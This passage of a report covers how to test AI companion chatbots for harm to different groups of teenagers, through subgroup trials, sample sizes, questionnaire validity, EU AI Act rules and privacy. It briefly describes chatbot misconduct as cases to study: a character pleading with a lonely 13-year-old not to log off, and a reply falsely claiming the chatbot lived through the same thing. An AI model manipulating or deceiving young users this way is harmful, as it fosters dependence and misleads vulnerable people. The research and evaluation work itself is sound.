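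The same proposal could work alongside an age limit. A company that blocked minors from romantic role-play could still offer a tested exercise to a 15-year-old who typed that she felt hopeless, then help her find a person to talk to. Schleider and Morris also think that notifying parents when a teenager seems to be in danger may help if companies explain the feature openly and use it only for real risks. Otherwise, they warn, it could discourage teenagers from confiding at all. An alert could help a parent intervene in time, but it could also reveal to an abusive parent what the teenager had said about them.

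## Designing evaluations that can detect differences between groups

Rules on AI companions may need to differ between groups of teenagers if the same chatbot affects those groups differently. Few studies so far have had enough participants to detect even a large difference, and some groups may not understand the questionnaires in the same way as others.

### How an average can hide opposite effects

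Suppose researchers randomly give half of 1,000 teenagers an AI companion for three months and ask the other half to keep a journal. Everyone then completes a questionnaire on which higher scores mean more loneliness.

| | Share of sample | Companion | Journal | Effect of companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socially anxious | 20% | 34 | 30 | +4 |
| Everyone else | 80% | 19 | 20 | −1 |
| Whole sample | 100% | 22 | 22 | 0 |

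A company could truthfully report that its AI companion has no average effect on loneliness even if it made socially anxious teenagers lonelier, as long as other teenagers became less lonely. Recruiting 10,000 teenagers instead of 1,000 would make the estimate of the average more precise, but that average still wouldn't reveal the harm to the anxious group.

The average effect also depends on who takes part. The same companion would seem to raise loneliness by 1 point in a sample where 40% were socially anxious, but to lower it by half a point where only 10% were. Two well-run trials could therefore find opposite average effects and both be correct.

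### Testing the difference itself

A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare whether the results are statistically significant. In a trial of 1,000 teenagers, 50 of them autistic, a companion might appear to raise loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations in both groups. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, would be about 0.06 for the 950 non-autistic teenagers and 0.28 for the 50 autistic ones. By the usual 5% criterion, an effect is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Only the result for non-autistic teenagers would meet this criterion, so a careless researcher might call the companion safe for autistic teenagers, even though the estimated effect is the same in both groups.

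Evaluators can also infer a difference between groups that the data don't support. If a companion's estimated harmful effect is 0.30 among anxious teenagers and 0.20 among others, with a standard error of 0.14 in each group, the first result is significant and the second is not. This looks like evidence that the companion harms only anxious teenagers. But the difference between the effects is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.20, and could easily be due to chance.

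Researchers need to test the difference in effect between the two groups directly, which statisticians call testing the interaction. In the earlier equation, the interaction is the term d, which combines use with a trait. Its 95% confidence interval in this example runs from −0.29 to 0.49. The interval includes zero, but the trial is too small to rule out a large difference, so the result does not show that the two groups respond alike.

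Researchers should also choose their comparisons in advance. A team that tests ten unrelated characteristics has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if none exists. The team should also decide beforehand whether to measure effects in percentage points or as risk ratios, because a difference between groups in percentage points may disappear when expressed as a risk ratio.

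### How many teenagers a trial needs

The sample size depends on how precisely a trial measures each group's effect. Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 and half of each group receives the companion. In a group of n teenagers, the standard error of the effect is 2/√n. If a subgroup makes up a share p of N participants, it has Np members and the rest of the sample has N(1−p). Adding the squares of the two standard errors and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference in effects:

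√(4/(Np) + 4/(N(1−p))) = 2/√(N·p(1−p))

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. At the 5% level, this requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, so the required sample is:

N = (5.6 / difference)² / (p(1−p))

The table shows the results for a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

| Subgroup's share of the sample | Total participants | Participants in the subgroup |
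|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,300 | 370 |
| 10% | 3,900 | 390 |
| 20% | 2,200 | 440 |
| 50% | 1,400 | 700 |

About 350 participants would be enough to detect an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between two groups in the size of that effect takes four times as many, even when the groups are the same size. If the difference is only 0.15, a trial needs about 5,600 participants with equal groups, or 29,000 if the subgroup is 5% of the sample. The trial that compared texting a peer with chatting to an AI friend had 296 students, divided among three activities.

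Recruiting a subgroup until it makes up half the sample cuts the total sample size needed by four-fifths, but it nearly doubles the number needed from the subgroup. If autistic teenagers are hard to recruit, a 20% share may be a better compromise. Researchers must also reweight the results before reporting an average for all teenagers. In the loneliness example, a sample that was half socially anxious would show an average increase of 1.5 points, although the average effect in the original mix of teenagers is zero.

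These figures are minimums. If a fifth of participants drop out, a trial that needs 1,400 has to start with 1,750. Mistaken labels can increase the required number even more. If 20% of the "autistic" group are not autistic and 20% of the comparison group are autistic but undiagnosed, a true difference of 0.3 shrinks to 0.18 in the data, and detecting it would take about 3,900 participants. For anxiety and depression, using the full range of symptom scores is usually better than dividing teenagers into two groups, which ignores differences in severity within each group.

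### Whether a score means the same thing in each group

A loneliness questionnaire has measurement invariance when equally lonely people tend to get the same score, whatever group they belong to. Loneliness questionnaires may lack this property for autistic teenagers. A widely used eight-item scale includes the statement "I am an outgoing person," and disagreeing with it raises the loneliness score. A quiet autistic boy who is content with one close friend could therefore seem lonelier than he is.

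Dependence scales have similar problems. Nagata and colleagues reprint an 11-item questionnaire on dependence on generative AI as an example of what clinicians could use with adolescents. Two of the items concern trouble completing work without AI and restlessness when AI is unavailable. A girl with ADHD who uses a chatbot to start her homework, and who is often restless anyway, might strongly agree with both. So might a newly arrived boy who needs it to translate his assignments. Strongly agreeing with both items instead of disagreeing adds 6 points to a total that runs from 11 to 55, although neither teenager depends on the chatbot emotionally.

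Some measurement errors cancel out in a randomized trial. If autistic teenagers score 3 points too high on a loneliness scale whether or not they use an AI companion, comparing the two arms of the trial removes the error. The same error would distort a survey that compared autistic and other teenagers' loneliness.

Trials are more likely to find a false difference between groups when a questionnaire understates change in one of them. Suppose a companion increases loneliness equally in English and Dari speakers, but vague wording in the Dari version means that Dari speakers' scores rise by 2 points instead of 4. The trial would find an interaction, with a larger effect in English speakers, only because of the wording.

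A companion can also change how teenagers interpret a question. Before the trial, a girl might say she has nobody to turn to. Three months later, she might say she has somebody, because she now counts the chatbot. Her score would improve even if she hadn't confided in another person, so researchers should ask about people and chatbots separately.

Researchers should ask teenagers from each group to explain the questionnaire's questions in their own words. Translating it into Dari and back into English would catch some errors, but not questions that the groups understand differently. Researchers should then check statistically whether each question works the same way across groups, which usually takes hundreds of people per group. If only 40 people in the trial speak a language, the interviews may have to suffice.

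Helpfulness ratings alone can't show why groups differ. In RAND's survey from early 2025, Black respondents were less likely to call a chatbot's advice helpful. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) presents this as a possible sign of poor cultural competence. These respondents may have received worse advice or judged similar advice more strictly, and researchers would have to read the replies to find out.

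### Outcomes that matter to each group

Trials should measure some outcomes for everyone, such as depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, so that researchers can compare groups. They also need outcomes that reflect how companions might help or harm a particular group:

| Group | Additional outcomes |
|---|---|
| Anxious teenagers | Feared situations they avoid, and how soon they seek reassurance again |
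| Depressed teenagers | Plans they keep, and whether they tell a person how they feel |
| Autistic teenagers | Satisfaction with friendships, effort spent on masking, and distress when a character changes |
| Teenagers with ADHD | Sleep, ability to stop chatting, and tasks finished with and without the chatbot |
| Recently migrated teenagers | Conversations with classmates, and whether referrals lead to help they can understand |

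Teenagers from these groups should help choose the outcomes, since adults may overlook what matters most to them.

The experts whom Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) consulted for *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* also wanted to define wellbeing more broadly than a clinical score does, to include the ability to tolerate frustration, learn from other people's reactions and think independently. These abilities are harder to measure than symptoms, and a teenager may not notice losing them while the chatbot is available.

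Neugnot-Cerioli cites an experiment in which access to a GPT-4 tutor improved high school students' practice work in mathematics, but those who had used an ordinary chat interface did worse once they lost access. A version that gave hints instead of answers reduced this problem. Something similar could happen with social skills, so trials of AI companions should also test how teenagers cope after a period without the chatbot.

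### Tests before release

Existing benchmarks rarely report results by group, so a staged program would begin with simulated teenagers in matched conversations. About 200 conversations per version would be enough to detect an increase in unsafe replies from 10% to 20%. Fluent speakers should write the messages in each language and include idioms of distress.

The company should set a minimum standard for every version. If it looked only at the average, good results in English could make up for dangerous failures in Dari.

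Graders should assess the relationship a chatbot offers as well as its advice. At a two-day workshop that Neugnot-Cerioli helped organize, participants compared two replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous. Both recommended a calm conversation, but in the second the chatbot also claimed to have gone through the same thing at that age. Both replies would pass a check for dangerous advice, although the second might encourage more attachment. Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that this way of rating replies still needs validation.

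### Trials that over-recruit key groups

Chatbots that pass could go on to trials with real teenagers. Researchers could randomly assign existing users to different versions of a companion, because it would be unethical to give a depressed 14-year-old a product they expect to harm her. One version might talk like a friend and remember everything, while the other might use a plainer tone and suggest breaks. The trial would show which design was safer for which group, but not whether some users would be better off with no companion. Clinicians independent of the company should monitor the participants and have the power to stop the trial.

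Because some teenagers belong to more than one group, a trial could enroll 350 who are both autistic and anxious, 350 who are only autistic, 350 who are only anxious and 350 who are neither. With these 1,400 participants, researchers could separate a difference linked to autism from one linked to anxiety, provided each was at least 0.3 standard deviations. They would need about 5,600 participants to detect an additional effect of the same size from having both conditions.

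Researchers should also recruit the groups from similar settings. If autistic participants come from clinics and the others from schools, any difference might reflect how unwell clinic patients are. Researchers could recruit recently migrated teenagers and classmates from the same neighborhood through schools with classes for newcomers. Both groups and their parents would need consent forms and questionnaires they can read.

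### Monitoring after release

Even a large trial can miss rare but serious crises. If 350 autistic teenagers use a companion and none has a serious crisis, the true risk could still be nearly 1 in 100. A product with a million autistic users could therefore harm thousands of them even if its trial recorded no crises.

Neugnot-Cerioli notes that chatbots can change substantially while researchers are still collecting data. Companies should repeat the simulated tests after each major update and record which version each user had, so that researchers can check whether harm rose after a change.

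To compare groups, researchers also need to know about users' health and background, which companies may not know and perhaps should not. Teenagers could volunteer to share their chats with a university and answer its questions about these subjects. The university could then tell the company if, for example, its chatbot often discourages autistic users from seeing friends, without identifying them. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the company would also have to provide anonymous figures on overall use and reported incidents. Regulators should decide beforehand which results would require the company to fix or pause the chatbot.

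### What the APA advisory asks for

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) supports many parts of such a program. It calls for independent testing before release, randomized trials with long follow-up, and access to company data. It asks researchers to identify which groups are especially vulnerable and include them in experiments. It also warns that chatbots may feed reassurance-seeking in people with anxiety or OCD, and asks clinicians to watch for such patterns in autistic patients too.

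However, its list of groups at particular risk includes neither people with ADHD nor recent migrants, though it does warn that models trained mostly on English-language, Western material may serve people from other cultures poorly. It gives no sample sizes and does not ask researchers to test whether effects differ between groups. A trial with 20 autistic participants would include that group, but could reliably detect only a very large effect in it, of about 1.25 standard deviations.

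The American Psychological Association's 2025 advisory *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* generally counts people aged 10 to 25 as adolescents. Under that definition, researchers could describe a sample of university students as adolescent, so they should report results for under-18s separately.

Mitchell Prinstein, the APA's chief of psychology, told US senators in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) that they need not wait for long-term studies before acting. He also asked them to fund such studies and ensure that independent scientists can get company data. These positions are compatible because companies can fix dangerous replies immediately, while a rule that restricts only autistic teenagers should require evidence that they face a greater risk.

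### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act contains a ban that could apply to some companions. Article 5(1)(b), as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The system must also materially distort people's behavior in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company need not intend this. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only if the system meets every condition.

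The Act could cover all minors because of their age, and many autistic teenagers because of disability. A refugee's circumstances might count as a specific social situation. Elsewhere, the Act links migrants' vulnerability to their dependence on public authorities (Oxford University Press, 2024), but that passage concerns AI in migration, asylum and border control, not chatbots.

It is less clear which companion features would break the law. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the European Commission interprets vulnerability broadly, to include cognitive and emotional susceptibility. Its examples include toys that encourage children to take risks. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the ban does not cover "lawful persuasion," in which a system works openly and people can make an informed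 choice. A character that pleads with a lonely 13-year-old not to log off might go beyond lawful persuasion, but a regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely, and good trials could provide that evidence.

The clause does not itself require companies to test their products by group or language, or to share data with researchers. It also seems to miss harm that comes from unequal quality. A chatbot that overlooks a suicidal message in Dari fails the user without exploiting her, so the ban would probably not apply even if Dari speakers came to far more harm than English speakers. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, addresses a different gap by recommending that the Act clearly recognize psychological damage from dependency, without requiring physical harm.

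### Stigma and privacy

Reporting results by group could do harm. If a trial found that companions made autistic teenagers lonelier, some parents and companies might treat every autistic teenager as fragile. Chatbots might do the same, since language models were more likely to advise against social events when told that a user was autistic. Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting which features caused the loneliness, and companies should not pass diagnoses to the chatbot without good reason. Publishing only averages would avoid this labelling but could leave autistic users' problems undetected.

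Collecting diagnoses also creates a record that someone could leak, sell or demand in court. Prinstein warns that the health information teenagers give chatbots could later affect their education, employment or insurance. Simulated tests avoid this problem because they need no real diagnoses. In trials, an independent team can hold the data and delete names early. Researchers studying migration can ask when a teenager arrived and what language she speaks at home, without asking about her family's legal status. They should also avoid publishing results for very small groups, because a table entry for one autistic Dari speaker at a named school could identify her to others there.

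### Whether patterns of use predict harm better

A more basic objection is that diagnoses may be the wrong categories. Two autistic girls can have very different friendships and reasons for using a chatbot, while a lonely autistic girl and a lonely non-autistic boy may use it in much the same way. Galli and Novelli similarly argue that the AI Act mostly treats vulnerability as a trait of certain people, when everyone who interacts with AI is vulnerable to some degree, depending on the AI's design and how they use it.

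Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, offer some support for this view. They surveyed 404 adults who regularly used companion chatbots and used a computer to sort them into seven groups with similar personalities, social lives and chatbot use. The table gives each group's profile. Scores are in standard deviations from the average of all users, and "problematic use" includes losing control of use and feeling bad without the chatbot.

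| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Adjusted Moderate Users | 23% | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled Dependent Users | 18% | −0.24 | 0.75 |
| Lonely Light Users | 15% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely Moderate Users | 14% | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| AI-Wary Light Users | 12% | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially Challenged Frequent Users | 11% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Disengaged Light Users | 8% | −0.01 | −0.56 |

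The Fulfilled Dependent Users and the Lonely Moderate Users both scored high on problematic use, but the first group was less lonely than average and the second much lonelier. A company that flagged everyone with signs of dependence would treat both groups alike. Liu and colleagues conclude that a single design may not suit all users and suggest tools that identify people at risk and adapt the chatbot to them.

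The profiles are too uncertain for that purpose. Their average silhouette score was −0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher scores mean that people clearly belong in their own profile. A score near zero means that many users fit a neighboring profile about as well as their own. The researchers also chose characteristics partly because they were correlated with the study's key variables, so the differences in loneliness between profiles are not surprising. Because everyone answered only once, the Lonely Moderate Users may have been just as lonely before they tried a chatbot.

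The survey also cannot show that profiles predict harm better than diagnoses, because it did not compare the two. The researchers did not ask whether participants were receiving mental health treatment. Neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and negative feelings that is closely related to anxiety, was one of the strongest predictors of loneliness in their analysis, while the length of chatbot sessions did not significantly predict it. These findings give no reason to ignore anxiety in favor of patterns of use.

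The study did find one interaction, in which longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness among people who were more drawn to someone close to them. But the result barely reached significance (p = 0.049) in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation in a new sample.

A large trial could settle whether diagnoses predict harm from a companion better than loneliness, motives and earlier use do. Researchers could record all of these before assigning participants to a version of the companion, then use half the participants to build a prediction from each set and test which works better in the other half. The measurements have to come first because the companion may itself change how people use it. A teenager who starts chatting until 3 a.m. during the trial may need help, but her new habit is partly a result of the product and cannot serve as a baseline.

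Even if patterns of use predict harm better, diagnoses and languages would remain useful for testing, because a chatbot can misunderstand a newcomer's first message before there is any pattern to analyze. Monitoring patterns would not solve the privacy problem either. The American Psychological Association wants legal protection against AI systems that infer people's mental states without their knowledge, which would include a tool that labeled a 15-year-old "socially challenged" without telling them.
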